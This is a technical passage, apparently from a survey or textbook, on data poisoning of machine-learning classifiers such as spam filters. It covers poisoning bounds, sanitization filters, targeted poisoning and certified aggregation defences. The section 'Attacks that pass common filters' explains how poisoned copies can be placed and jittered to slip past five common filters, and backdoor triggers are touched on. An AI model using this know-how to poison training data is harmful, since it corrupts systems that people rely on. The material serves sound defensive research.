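In practice, the provider has to estimate the centroids from the received sample. Suppose the adversary inserts p spam-labelled examples for every clean spam message, all at the same point. These examples pull the centroid towards themselves, so they can lie up to (1 + p)r from the original centroid and still be within r of the new one, which moves the centroid by up to pr. If the classes are equally large, adding 3% to the clean data gives p = 0.06 and adding 30% gives p = 0.6.

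Steinhardt and colleagues certified that inserting up to 5% poisoned examples could raise the training loss on MNIST to at most 0.12. With 30% inserted, their attack raised the test error to 40% on MNIST and 22% on Dogfish. The attack shifted one class centroid far enough to rotate the line between the two centroids, so the slab filter admitted examples that lay well beyond the opposite class.

The upper bounds are also less reliable here. The adversary's best examples now depend on each other through the centroids, and swapping the minimum and maximum no longer yields a matching attack. For the hinge loss, the adversary needs at most four distinct points, and solving a small optimisation problem gives their best positions once the proportion of copies at each point is fixed. But Steinhardt and colleagues searched over these proportions at random, so they may have missed the worst case.

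A provider can avoid the problem by fitting the filter on verified examples. According to *SAGE*, published defences assume anything from 100 such examples to 20% of the training data. De-Pois, which uses 20%, reports that its accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the share shrank towards 0.5%. Small verified sets are a particular problem when there are many features. For example, with 5,000 independent features of standard deviation s, the average of 100 examples is typically about 7s from the true centroid. A provider with very many verified examples avoids this difficulty, but it could also train on those alone instead of filtering.

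### Testing the two assumptions

The derivation bounds the hinge loss on the clean training sample. To say anything about new cases, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that training loss and test loss are close. They support this with a theorem that plays the same role as Δ did for ERM. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every classifier in the class is at most

$$\rho R\left(\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right)$$

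where R is the length of the longest input, so ρR is the largest score any allowed classifier can give. A classifier needs scores of at least 1 to bring the hinge loss to zero, so ρR cannot usefully be less than 1. At ρR = 1 and 95% confidence, the gap is up to 0.028 for the 13,007 MNIST images and 0.076 for the 1,800 Dogfish images. The fully proven bound for Dogfish is then at least 17.6%, not 10%, and it grows quickly if the classifier needs larger scores. The observed test errors of at most 4% suggest that the real gap was much smaller, but they cover only the attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues tried.

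Lowering ρ, or penalising large weights, narrows the gap but can also help the adversary. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) varied this penalty a hundredfold on Enron, a dataset of 4,137 emails, while inserting the same poisoned examples. With the sphere filter in place, a stronger penalty generally led to more test errors. A heavily penalised classifier is less able to fit the poisoned and clean examples at once, so it fits the clean ones worse.

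The other assumption is that the clean examples outside F matter little, since the bound treats the learner as if it had trained on them. This can easily be wrong. If the new bank's mail looks unlike other genuine mail, the filter may discard all of it and leave the learner with no examples of it.

If the adversary cannot influence the filter, we can replace this assumption with a worst case. The derivation still holds for the clean examples inside F, and we assume the classifier gets all the others wrong. The bound on clean errors therefore rises by the share of clean examples that the filter removes. This increase is tolerable for a filter that removes 5%, but Steinhardt and colleagues mention thresholds that remove 30%.

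The argument also requires a convex loss. With a neural network, the adversary might steer training into a bad local minimum, and the upper bound would no longer hold.

### Attacks that pass common filters

Koh and colleagues tested five filters, all fitted on the received data and set to discard 5% of each class. They designed attacks to get past all five at once.

| Filter | Discards examples that | Why the attack passes |
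|---|---|---|
| Sphere | lie far from the centroid of their class | the attack only searches inside the sphere |
| Slab | lie far from it along the line between the centroids | the attack only searches inside the slab |
| Loss | have a high loss under a classifier trained on all the data | many copies in one place give the classifier a reason to fit them |
| Low-rank | point away from the few directions that explain most of the data | many copies make their own direction one of these |
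| Nearest neighbour | lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | the copies are each other's neighbours |

Three of these filters fail because they look for isolated points, and the adversary can put many examples in the same place. Koh and colleagues prove that if the feasible set for each label is convex, any support vector machine that k inserted examples can produce can also be produced by k examples at just two points, one for each label. The proof allows a fractional number of copies at each point. The adversary can add a little random noise to the copies so that a provider can't remove them by deleting exact duplicates.

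In the fastest attack, the attacker first chooses a bad classifier for the learner to end up with. To find one, Koh and colleagues flip the labels of some test examples, add them to the clean data and train on the result. The resulting classifiers make many test errors but have a fairly low loss on clean data. The attacker then searches for two points whose pushes on the weights exactly balance those of the clean examples at the chosen classifier. If the search succeeds, training stops at that classifier. The attack took 27 seconds to reach a test error of 17% on Enron, while an older approach that adjusts the points step by step took almost five hours.

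With 3% poisoned data added to the training set, the best attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever of the five filters the provider used. They barely changed the error on MNIST 1 against 7 and raised it from 1% to 8% on Dogfish. These results agree with the certificates, which guaranteed protection for the image data but not for the text.

The adversary in these tests knew the learner's loss function and even the test set. When the learner used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss the adversary expected, the loss filter stopped much of the damage, while the other four filters did no better than before. But a provider cannot count on keeping such details secret, and an adversary can allow for some uncertainty by choosing examples with a safely low loss.

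Better outlier detectors may not solve the problem. Koh and colleagues point out that an adversary could shift averages substantially even if the data were normally distributed and the defender had a perfect model of the clean distribution, because each inserted example can look plausible by itself.

### Which data sets resist poisoning

Suya and colleagues looked for properties of the data that explain these differences. They project everything onto the weights of the classifier trained on clean data and measure three things: the separation between the class averages, the spread within the classes, and the width of the region in which the adversary may place examples. For the hinge loss, their bound on the risk is

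$$L(\theta_c) + \eta\,(1 + \text{width})$$

where θ_c is the classifier trained on clean data and L now stands for its average loss on the whole distribution. This has the same form as U(θ), but with θ_c in place of the best θ and a simple overestimate of the largest loss. Good separation and low spread keep L(θ_c) small, and a narrow region keeps the tampering term small.

The table gives their results for support vector machines trained without any filter and with 3% inserted data. Adult consists of census records. For "Enron, filtered", they removed the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary.

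| Data set | Error without tampering | Increase under the best attack, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 against 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST 1 against 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| MNIST 4 against 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
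| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Error on clean data is a poor predictor of how easily a dataset can be poisoned. The filtered Enron data have the lowest error but are the easiest to poison, while Adult is hard to poison even though its error is by far the highest.

The bound is much too pessimistic as a forecast. If the class averages have scores of 1 and −1, a separation of 2, the tampering term is 0.28 for MNIST 6 against 9, ten times the largest increase that any attack achieved. For Enron the term is about 6, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. Suya and colleagues present the link between the ratios and the damage as a correlation, and it rests on only seven data sets. But in preliminary tests on MNIST 1 against 7, gradually changing one property while holding the other fixed also changed the vulnerability gradually.

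The ratios also help explain what a filter achieves. When Suya and colleagues applied the sphere and slab filters to Enron, separation divided by width rose from 0.01 to 0.11, and the error under the best attack fell from 34.8% to 28.8%. The filters helped by narrowing the region, but they did not improve the poor separation of the classes.

### Resilience as a property of a set of points

In robust statistics, "resilience" has another meaning. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, use the word for a set of points whose large subsets all have nearly the same mean. A set S is (σ, β)-resilient around a point μ if

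$$\Big\|\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T} x_i - \mu\Big\| \le \sigma \quad\text{for every } T\subseteq S \text{ with } |T|\ge(1-\beta)|S|$$

This describes the data and involves no learner or test error, unlike a resilience bound or the g-resilience of Park and colleagues.

Resilience makes it possible to estimate a mean despite tampering. Suppose the adversary adds 100 points to 900 clean ones, and the clean set is (σ, 1/9)-resilient. The estimator finds any 900 of the 1,000 points that form a (σ, 1/9)-resilient set. This set may contain inserted points, but it shares at least 800 points with the clean set, which is eight ninths of each. The mean of the shared points is therefore within σ of the centre of both sets, so the two centres are at most 2σ apart.

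Unlike a sphere filter, this method does not get worse as the number of features grows. In the earlier example of 5,000 independent features with standard deviation s, clean examples lie about 71s from their centroid, so the sphere needs roughly that radius, and an adversary with p = 0.06 can move the centroid by about 4.2s. If the variance of the clean examples is at most s² in every direction, deleting 6% of them moves their mean by at most 0.25s. The resilience argument then limits this method's error to about 0.5s.

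Searching through all subsets would take exponential time, so practical methods look for a direction in which the received points vary too much, then remove or down-weight the points responsible. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant justify this focus on variance by proving that, for Euclidean distance, any set whose mean stays stable after deleting any half of its points contains a core of at least half the points with bounded variance in every direction.

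### What such filters guarantee for classifiers

A good classifier takes more than a good estimate of a mean, but training uses a mean at every step, because the gradient of the loss is the average of the individual examples' gradients. In 2018, Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues used this to build Sever, a practical algorithm that removes examples with outlying gradients. Koh and colleagues considered its first results promising but noted that nobody had yet designed attacks against it. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested Sever and two other defences on regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class. In most cases, all three did well when the share of poisoned data was low and worse when it was high.

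For linear classifiers, variance filtering gives proven bounds on risk. *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2020) explains why. Inserted examples can seriously distort the hinge loss only if they greatly increase the variance of some candidate classifier's scores. A filter that checks this variance for every candidate will therefore detect such examples.

Shen uses this to explain how a reweighted hinge loss can tolerate a fixed tampering rate. In Talwar's proof, the push from the clean examples is proportional to the margin γ but the push from the tampered ones is not, so the tolerated rate shrinks with γ. Shen first gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted average of (w·x)² is at most some v in every direction w. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the tampered examples can then push with a combined strength of at most

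$$\sqrt{\eta\, v}$$

per example in the sample. Under Shen's assumptions, v is at most a constant times γ², so this push is at most a constant times √η·γ. Both sides are now proportional to γ, which cancels, and only a condition on η remains.

The theorem is still far from practical use, because its formula requires more than 100 billion examples for 50 features, an error of 5% and 95% confidence. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* adds a preliminary filter that removes examples with an extreme value in any single feature.

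The most general result so far is the algorithm by Klivans and colleagues that comes within any chosen ε of the 2η limit. It compares the received sample with a reference sample of clean, unlabelled inputs. In each round, it searches for a polynomial whose average is close to zero over the reference sample but high over the received one. It then discards the received examples on which the polynomial takes its most extreme values. It sets the cut-off so that the received sample has at least R times as many examples beyond it as expected from the reference sample, which means that only about one in R discarded examples is clean. When no such polynomial remains, the learner fits a polynomial to the labels. Some inserted examples survive, but too few of them have extreme values to distort the fit.

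Choosing a larger R makes the filter more cautious, and the method then works even if most of the data are poisoned. The adversary may add any number of examples but not remove clean ones. Apart from ε, the guaranteed error is

$$\frac{\text{errors of the best rule on the whole received sample}}{\text{number of clean examples}}$$

Suppose the adversary adds 1,000 messages to 1,000 clean ones, and the best rule in the class gets 200 of the 2,000 wrong. The learner's risk is at most about 20%. If the inserted messages are so contradictory that even the best rule makes 600 errors, the bound is 60%, which is useless. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a risk below half of this bound, even if some rule classifies all the clean messages correctly.

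Tolerating so much tampering requires the class to meet a stricter condition, that polynomials closely approximate each rule from both above and below. It also takes more computing time. For a rule that flags a message only when k linear conditions all hold, the exponent of the running time grows with k⁶ when half the data are poisoned, but with log k under a budget of changes.

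## When the attacker aims at a single test case

The bounds so far limit the average error over all future mail. A spammer who wants one phishing message to reach one customer can use the whole tampering budget on that message. The provider does not know which message to protect, so it has to guard against an attack on any of them.

### Targeted risk

The targeted risk of a learner is the probability that the adversary could make it misclassify a fresh message, given that they see the message and its correct label before tampering:

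$$R^{\text{tar}}_k(A,S) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,A(S')(x)\neq y \ \text{ for at least one } S'\in T_k(S)\,\big]$$

To compare this with the ordinary worst-case risk, write 𝟙[·] for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

$$R_k(A,S)=\max_{S'\in T_k(S)}\mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{1}[A(S')(x)\neq y]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\max_{S'\in T_k(S)}\mathbb{1}[A(S')(x)\neq y]=R^{\text{tar}}_k(A,S)$$

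On the left, the adversary must choose one tampered sample for all future mail, while on the right they can choose a different one for each message, so the right side is never smaller than the left. If the learner is randomized, its probability of error on the message replaces the 0 or 1.

A targeted risk of 30% means that the adversary could have picked any message in 30% of the mail and made the filter get that one wrong. The filter need not misclassify 30% of all mail, because the provider trains on only one sample.

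### ERM's errors can land anywhere

Suppose all mail consists of 100 equally common newsletters, and the class contains every way of labelling them, so d = 100. The clean sample has 10,000 messages, with 100 copies of each newsletter, and ERM gives each newsletter its majority label. With a budget of 60, the adversary can flip 51 labels and reverse the majority for one newsletter, but cannot reverse a second. The risk is therefore at most 1%, within the 2k/n bound of 1.2%. But the adversary can choose any newsletter to reverse, so the targeted risk is 100%.

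The attacker's budget is 0.6% of the sample but 60% of the target's examples. With d equally common messages, each has n/d examples, so a fraction η of the whole sample equals a fraction dη of the target's examples.

ERM can fail against such an attacker even when the VC dimension d is low. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) gives an example with d = 3. The inputs lie on two horizontal circles, one above the other, and only those on the upper circle are spam. The classifiers are planes through the point midway between the two centres. The adversary picks a short arc around the target and the diametrically opposite arc on the other circle, and flips all the labels on both. A tilted plane now fits every label the learner receives, and ERM chooses that plane or one very close to it. If the two arcs hold 1% of the inputs, the tilted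 plane misclassifies only that 1%, which always includes the target.

Gao and colleagues prove that the same attack, with a little randomness in where the arcs lie, defeats every learner whose error on clean data shrinks to zero for all distributions as the sample grows. The received sample looks exactly like a clean sample drawn when the tilted plane is the true rule, so a learner that would classify the target correctly under that rule must get it wrong here. The attack works at any fixed tampering rate, however small, if the sample is large enough.

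In experiments on real data, Gao and colleagues also found that the more accurate methods they tried, such as convolutional neural networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted attacks. They suggest that an attacker can more easily cause an error on a single test case when the model fits the training data more closely.

### When the tampering rate shrinks

A learner can resist the attack if the adversary's share of the data shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the adversary can change 100 of a million messages, and the provider trains on 100 randomly chosen messages and ignores the rest. The chance that any of those 100 was tampered with is at most 100 × 100/1,000,000, or 1%. In general, when the adversary can change k of n messages, Gao and colleagues use a random subsample of √(n/k) messages, which includes a tampered one with probability at most √(k/n). As long as k grows more slowly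 than n, the subsample keeps growing while this probability falls to zero.

The random choice has to stay secret until the adversary has finished. A provider that cannot keep it secret can instead split the sample into about √(nk) groups, train a classifier on each and take a majority vote. In the example, that makes 10,000 groups of 100 messages, and the adversary can tamper with at most 1% of the groups.

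### A fixed tampering rate: errors of order dη

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) determined how the best possible error depends on d and η when the tampering rate stays fixed and some rule in the class makes no errors. Its learner also takes a vote, but uses about 7k groups of n/(7k) messages each.

The adversary can reach at most k of the groups, about one in seven. If fewer than a sixth of the classifiers would have misclassified the target after clean training, fewer than a third misclassify it after the tampering, and the majority is still right. The average share of wrong votes on a clean sample equals the risk of a single classifier. By Markov's inequality, this share reaches a sixth with probability at most six times that risk. Hanneke and colleagues train each classifier with an algorithm whose average risk on s clean examples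 is at most d/(s + 1). Since s is about 1/(7η), this gives

$$R^{\text{tar}} \le 6\cdot 7\,d\eta = 42\,d\eta$$

on average over clean samples. For the 50-word filter, with a million messages of which the adversary can change 100, the bound is 21%. The tampering term in ERM's bound on ordinary risk is 0.02% for the same data.

This does not contradict the example with the circles. Each classifier trains on only 1/(7η) messages, however large the whole sample is. A kind of message that makes up a share η of the mail is missing from about 87% of these training sets, so it has little influence on the vote, and flipping the labels on a short arc no longer works. But genuine kinds of mail that are equally rare also have little influence. The vote's error on clean data therefore doesn't shrink to zero for every distribution, and the theorem of Gao and colleagues covers only learners whose error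 does.

No learner can improve on the order dη. Suppose one very common message makes up most of the mail, and each of d − 1 rare newsletters makes up a share η/2. Each rare newsletter then has about k/2 copies in the sample, so the adversary can usually relabel every copy of the one they are targeting, leaving the learner to guess. An adversary who does not know the target can spoil only about two of the newsletters, which affects at most a share η of the provider's mail. From this, Hanneke and colleagues derive a lower limit of dη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller. They list closing the gap between the upper and lower limits, a factor of more than 1,000, as an open problem.

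The learner outputs a committee of classifiers. If the provider needs a single linear filter, Hanneke and colleagues construct one that agrees with the committee wherever its majority is large enough. The bound then becomes 20d³η. For the 50-word filter, this is useful only if the adversary changes fewer than one message in 2.6 million.

### The poisoned coin

The situation is worse when no rule is perfect. Suppose customers disagree about whether a newsletter is spam, and the provider has to predict one customer's verdict. Each of the n training verdicts is an independent coin toss that comes up "spam" with probability p, and the target verdict is drawn the same way. The adversary sees the target verdict and then changes up to ηn of the training verdicts. Even without tampering, no learner can get its error below the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the useful measure is the excess error above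 that level.

Suppose a fair coin decides every verdict, and a learner predicts the majority of its 10,000 training verdicts. The number of "spam" verdicts differs from 5,000 by more than 150 only about 0.3% of the time. By changing about 150 verdicts, or 1.5% of the sample, the adversary can nearly always make the majority differ from the target's true verdict. This raises the learner's error on the target from 50% to almost 100%.

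Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has such a weak point. If all the training verdicts are "not spam", the learner has to predict "not spam", or it would be wrong every time for a coin with p = 0. Likewise, it has to predict "spam" when all of them are "spam". As p rises from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner predicts "spam" changes continuously from 0 to 1, so it must be exactly one half for some coin. For that coin, an inequality by Michel Talagrand implies that almost every sample can be made to lead to the other prediction by changing a few multiples of √n verdicts. With 10,000 verdicts, 315 changes are enough to make any deterministic learner wrong 99.99% of the time.

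Hanneke and colleagues describe the error under this attack as "at least twice the optimum", while *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* describes the error under the same attack as "close to 1". The optimum for a coin is at most one half, so an error close to 1 is about twice the optimum or more.

The weaker wording has its use, because Hanneke and colleagues also have a deterministic learner with a guarantee of the form

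$$R^{\text{tar}} \le C\cdot R(h^*) + c\,d\eta$$

for some constants C and c. The attack shows that C must be at least 2. If the best rule errs on half the mail, this guarantee is empty, as the attack requires. If the best rule errs on very little of it, the guarantee can still be worth having. Near-total failure happens at the coin where the learner is evenly divided, and a sensible learner is evenly divided only when the coin is close to fair.

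### How few changes it takes

Talagrand's inequality also applies when errors on the target are rare. Suppose that, over the random draw of the clean sample, a deterministic learner gets a particular message wrong with probability p. The probability that a clean sample is more than k changes away from one that causes the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{p}\,e^{-k^2/n}$$

If p is 1% and n is 10,000, about 230 changes raise the probability of an error to 50%, and just over 300 raise it to 99%. With a million messages, reaching 50% takes about 2,300 changes, or 0.23% of the sample.

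Saeed Mahloujifar, Mohammad Mahmoody and Omid Etesami studied this kind of error amplification before the results on optimal rates. According to Hanneke and colleagues, that work shows how an attacker can raise the error on a chosen case from, say, 0.01 to 0.5, but does not address what share of all cases is vulnerable.

That share can be small, because the attack needs a learner that already has some chance p of failing on the target. If p is as low as e^(−n/100), then under the formula the adversary can succeed only by tampering with about a tenth of the sample. Messages that resemble thousands of training examples may well be this safe.

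### Random predictions bring the excess down to √(dη)

A learner can avoid the coin attack by basing its prediction on a small random subsample. Suppose the adversary can change 1% of the verdicts, and the learner predicts the majority verdict among 101 drawn at random. On average, only about one of these has been tampered with, and one verdict rarely decides the majority. For a fair coin and a large sample, the adversary can raise the error from 50% to about 58%, compared with almost 100% for a deterministic learner. With a subsample of about 1/η verdicts, the excess error is of order √η for every coin.

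No learner can do fundamentally better. For a coin with p = 40%, predicting "spam" leads to 20 percentage points more errors than predicting "not spam", so a good learner rarely does it. For p = 60%, a good learner nearly always predicts "spam". If the probability of this prediction rises from 10% to 90% between the two coins, and we divide the range of p into ten steps of two percentage points, at least one step must raise the probability by 8 points or more. With η = 1% again, the adversary picks the coin in the middle of that step and shifts the training verdicts by one point in the harmful direction. This adds at least 4 points to the error.

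With d coins instead of one, each has about n/d of the training labels, so the tampering rate on the target coin is again dη and the excess error should be of order √(dη). *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* points out a gap in this argument. The adversary has to fix all the coins' biases in advance, and if these follow a pattern, the learner might infer the target coin's bias from the other, untampered coins. Drawing the biases independently at random prevents this inference.

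More data doesn't help if the tampering rate stays the same. The paper shows that, for every learner, there is a single distribution that keeps the excess error at this level for infinitely many sample sizes.

### Choosing rules with exponential weights

For general classes, training on a random subsample is not enough, because a few tampered examples might change the resulting classifier completely. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* instead draws a rule from the class at random and favours those with few errors. For a finite class H, the probability of choosing rule h is proportional to

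$$e^{-t\,\hat R_{S'}(h)}, \qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|}{\eta}}$$

A large t makes the learner behave almost like ERM, which is accurate but easy to manipulate. With t = 0, the learner would ignore the data, so tampering would have no effect.

Tampering changes each rule's empirical risk by at most η. Its weight therefore changes by at most a factor of e^(tη), and so does the sum of all the weights. It follows that the probability of choosing any given rule changes by at most a factor of e^(2tη). The learner errs on the target when it chooses a rule that gets the target wrong, so the probability of an error can grow by no more than the same factor. On clean data, drawing a rule at random costs at most ln|H|/t compared with picking the best one. Together, on average over clean samples,

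$$R^{\text{tar}} \le e^{2t\eta}\left(R(h^*)+\frac{\ln|H|}{t}+4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|)}{n}}\right)$$

With the 1,000 single-word rules, a million messages and 100 changes, t is about 263. A rule with one percentage point more training error than another is then 14 times less likely to be chosen. Tampering can multiply the probability of an error on any message by at most 1.054. If the best rule misclassifies 10% of mail, the targeted risk is at most 14.5%.

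An infinite class first has to be reduced to a finite list of rules. The learner draws a random subsample of about √(d/η) examples, small enough that it probably contains no tampered ones, and keeps one rule for each way in which the class can label them. It then applies the exponential weights to this list, using other examples. The result is an excess error of at most

$$36\sqrt{d\eta}\,\ln\frac{e}{d\eta}$$

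which matches the lower limit up to the logarithm and a constant. As a number it is very weak. For the 50-word filter, it falls below 100% only if the adversary changes fewer than about one message in 12 million.

### An adversary who sees the random bits

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that a randomized learner can keep the same guarantee even when the adversary knows its random choices, if it uses its randomness in the right way. This may be surprising, because fixing the random bits turns it into a deterministic learner, and every deterministic learner fails on some coin.

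The learner draws a single number r between 0 and 1. For each message, it computes the probability q that the original random learner would predict "spam", and it predicts "spam" exactly when r ≤ q. In the example with 101 verdicts, the adversary can push q anywhere between about 42% and 58%. If r is 0.3 or 0.7, seeing r doesn't help the adversary, because no permitted tampering changes the prediction. If r is 0.5, the adversary can always force an error. Averaged over r, the error is 58%, the same as when r is secret.

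For each value of r, some coin makes the learner fail. But the coin is fixed before the learner draws r, and any one coin causes failure for only a few values of r. An adversary who could choose the coin after seeing r could always make the learner fail, as in the deterministic case.

### Predictions that come with a guarantee

Targeted risk is still an average over messages, so a customer cannot use it to decide whether to trust a particular prediction. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) design a learner that outputs a number with each prediction. The prediction is correct as long as the adversary changed no more than that many examples and some rule in the class is perfect.

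This guarantee is stronger than a per-case certificate, which only shows that tampering cannot change the prediction. For example, a filter that lets every message through has such a certificate for every message at any budget, even though it misclassifies all the spam.

To classify a message, the learner compares the best rule for each label. Suppose the best rule that flags the message makes 12 errors on the received sample, and the best rule that lets it through makes 85. If the message were not spam, the true rule would be among those that let it through, so the adversary would have had to change at least 85 examples. The learner therefore predicts "spam" and guarantees the prediction against up to 84 changes. If the two rules make the same number of errors, it gives no guarantee.

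Each of the two counts takes one run of ERM. The learner adds n + 1 copies of the message to the sample, all with the label in question. A rule that gets the message wrong then makes more errors than one that gets only everything else wrong, so ERM must return a rule that gives the message that label.

In the attack on the 100 newsletters, the adversary flipped 51 of the target's 100 labels. This learner also predicts the wrong label, because the wrong label leads to 49 errors and the correct label leads to 51. But it guarantees the prediction only against 50 changes. A provider that assumes a budget of 60 changes can see that this guarantee is too weak and ask a person to check the message. The adversary can still make the learner withhold its guarantee, but cannot make a provider that has assumed the right budget accept a wrong prediction.

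Balcan and colleagues also determine which messages keep a guarantee of at least k under every attack with budget k. They are the messages on which the true rule agrees with every rule that differs from it on at most 2k clean examples. No learner of this kind can protect any other message, because if a rule disagrees with the true one about the message and about at most 2k clean examples, the adversary can relabel half of those examples and make the two rules indistinguishable, as with the newsletter behind the 2η limit.

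The provider cannot see the clean sample, but it can test a message using the sample it received. If the message has a guarantee of at least 3k on that sample, its guarantee would have been at least k under any tampering within the adversary's budget.

How many messages qualify depends on the class and the distribution. For linear classifiers with m features, boundaries through the origin and inputs spread evenly over a ball, the share without a guarantee is at most

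$$\pi\sqrt{m}\,(2\eta+\varepsilon)$$

where ε is the sampling error. With nine features, 1% tampering and a sampling error of 0.1%, more than 80% of inputs have a guarantee. With 50 features, the formula still promises 53%.

ERM is intractable for linear classifiers in general, so Balcan and colleagues also give a fast version for log-concave inputs and malicious noise. It finds one classifier with low error and guarantees the prediction for inputs far enough from its boundary. All other low-error classifiers have boundaries at nearly the same angle, so they agree on those inputs.

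The guarantee is weaker on real mail, where no rule is perfect. The adversary can then cause a wrong prediction that carries a guarantee, but only on a message that every low-error rule in the class also gets wrong.

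## Voting over separately trained models

The committees of Hanneke and colleagues limit the targeted risk on average over clean samples. A similar vote can also guarantee the mail provider, for each message, that the filter's answer will stay the same under up to a certain number of changes to the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) showed how to compute this number for any kind of model, including neural networks.

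### One example, one vote

As in those committees, each model trains on its own part of the data, and the class with the most votes wins.

The part an example is assigned to should depend only on that example's content. If the provider instead put the first ten messages in part 1, the next ten in part 2 and so on, inserting one message at the front would push a message from each part into the next and change every model. Levine and Feizi use a hash function, a fixed formula that turns an example's content into a part number. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. Tampering with other examples therefore cannot move an image to a different part. An adversary who knows the formula can choose which part each planted example goes into, but each one still goes into only one part.

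Each model must also depend only on the contents of its part. Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and use the part's number as the random seed. They also had to correct the training recipe they borrowed because it rescaled images using statistics from the whole training set, so one planted image could have slightly altered every model.

Suppose class a wins with n_a votes and a rival b has n_b. If the adversary inserts or deletes r examples, at most r parts change, so at most r votes change. In the worst case, all of these votes move from a to b. Class a still wins if

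$$n_a - r > n_b + r$$

or if the two sides are equal and the tie rule favours a. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the classes. Write t_b = 1 if a tie between a and b goes to b, and t_b = 0 otherwise. The certified radius is then

$$r(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - \max_{b\neq a}(n_b + t_b)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

If 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "spam", 20 changes can at worst produce a tie. The radius is 20 if ties go to "spam" and 19 if they go to "not spam".

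Replacing a message counts as one deletion and one insertion, which may affect two different parts. A radius of 20 therefore covers only ten replaced messages. It covers 20 flipped labels if the hash function ignores the label, because each message then stays in the same part.

The provider can compute the radius from the received sample. If the number of changes the adversary made is within the radius, training on the clean sample would have given the same answer, because undoing those changes would not alter it. That answer may still be wrong, so researchers also report certified accuracy, which they measure by training on clean benchmark data. If the certified accuracy at 20 changes is 80%, an adversary who makes up to 20 changes can cause an error on at most 20% of the test cases, even if they tailor the tampering to each one.

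Unlike a bound on risk, these certificates can also rule out backdoors, because they apply to any input, including a message that contains the trigger phrase. If the vote on that message has a radius of 20, planting 20 examples cannot change it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protection assumes the trigger alone does not make cleanly trained models vote for the wrong class.

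### More parts, weaker models

The radius never exceeds half the number of models. Splitting the training data into more parts raises this limit but leaves each model less data to learn from. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for insertions and deletions. The median radius is the number of changes at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Data | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
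|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all ten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

These were the first certificates of this kind against arbitrary insertions and deletions. On MNIST, the median radius of 448 is about 0.7% of the 60,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, the best median is nine images out of 50,000, or about 0.02%. With 1,000 parts there is no median, because the vote is right on fewer than half of the test images even without tampering.

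The best number of parts depends on the number of changes allowed. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. At 10 changes, certified accuracy was 46% with 50 parts and 44% with 250. At 20 changes, it was 19% with 50 parts and 34% with 250.

If the adversary can only flip labels, all the images are genuine, so the models can share features that a network learns from the entire training set without labels. Each model then needs its own part only for the labels. Levine and Feizi's version for this case raised the accuracy of the vote on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts from 44.5% to 89.0%, with a median radius of 392 flips.

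They took this idea to its limit on MNIST 1 against 7, with a single labelled image in each of the 13,007 parts. The learner first sorts the unlabelled images into two clusters, and each label then counts as one vote on which cluster is which digit. Certified accuracy was 95.5% with 5,952 labels flipped, nearly 46% of the total. This works only because the clusters match the digits almost perfectly before the learner sees any labels.

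### Two ways to widen the margin

Finite Aggregation, proposed by Wang and colleagues, lets the training sets overlap. For example, one could split the sample into 800 pieces instead of 50 and train 800 models on 16 pieces each. Each model still trains on one fiftieth of the data, and each example is still used to train one fiftieth of the models.

The improvement comes from counting the damage more carefully. Suppose 16 models share a piece, and 11 vote for the winner while five already vote for the rival. An adversary who controls all 16 can reduce the winner's lead over the rival by 22 votes, whereas the original count would allow for 32. The new certificate calculates this number for every piece and adds up the r largest. For a given set of votes, it is never worse than assuming maximum damage from every change, but it requires training 16 times as many models.

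*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the two classes with the most votes. In this round, each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. This makes use of the scores a neural network gives to every class, whereas an ordinary vote uses only each model's top-scoring class.

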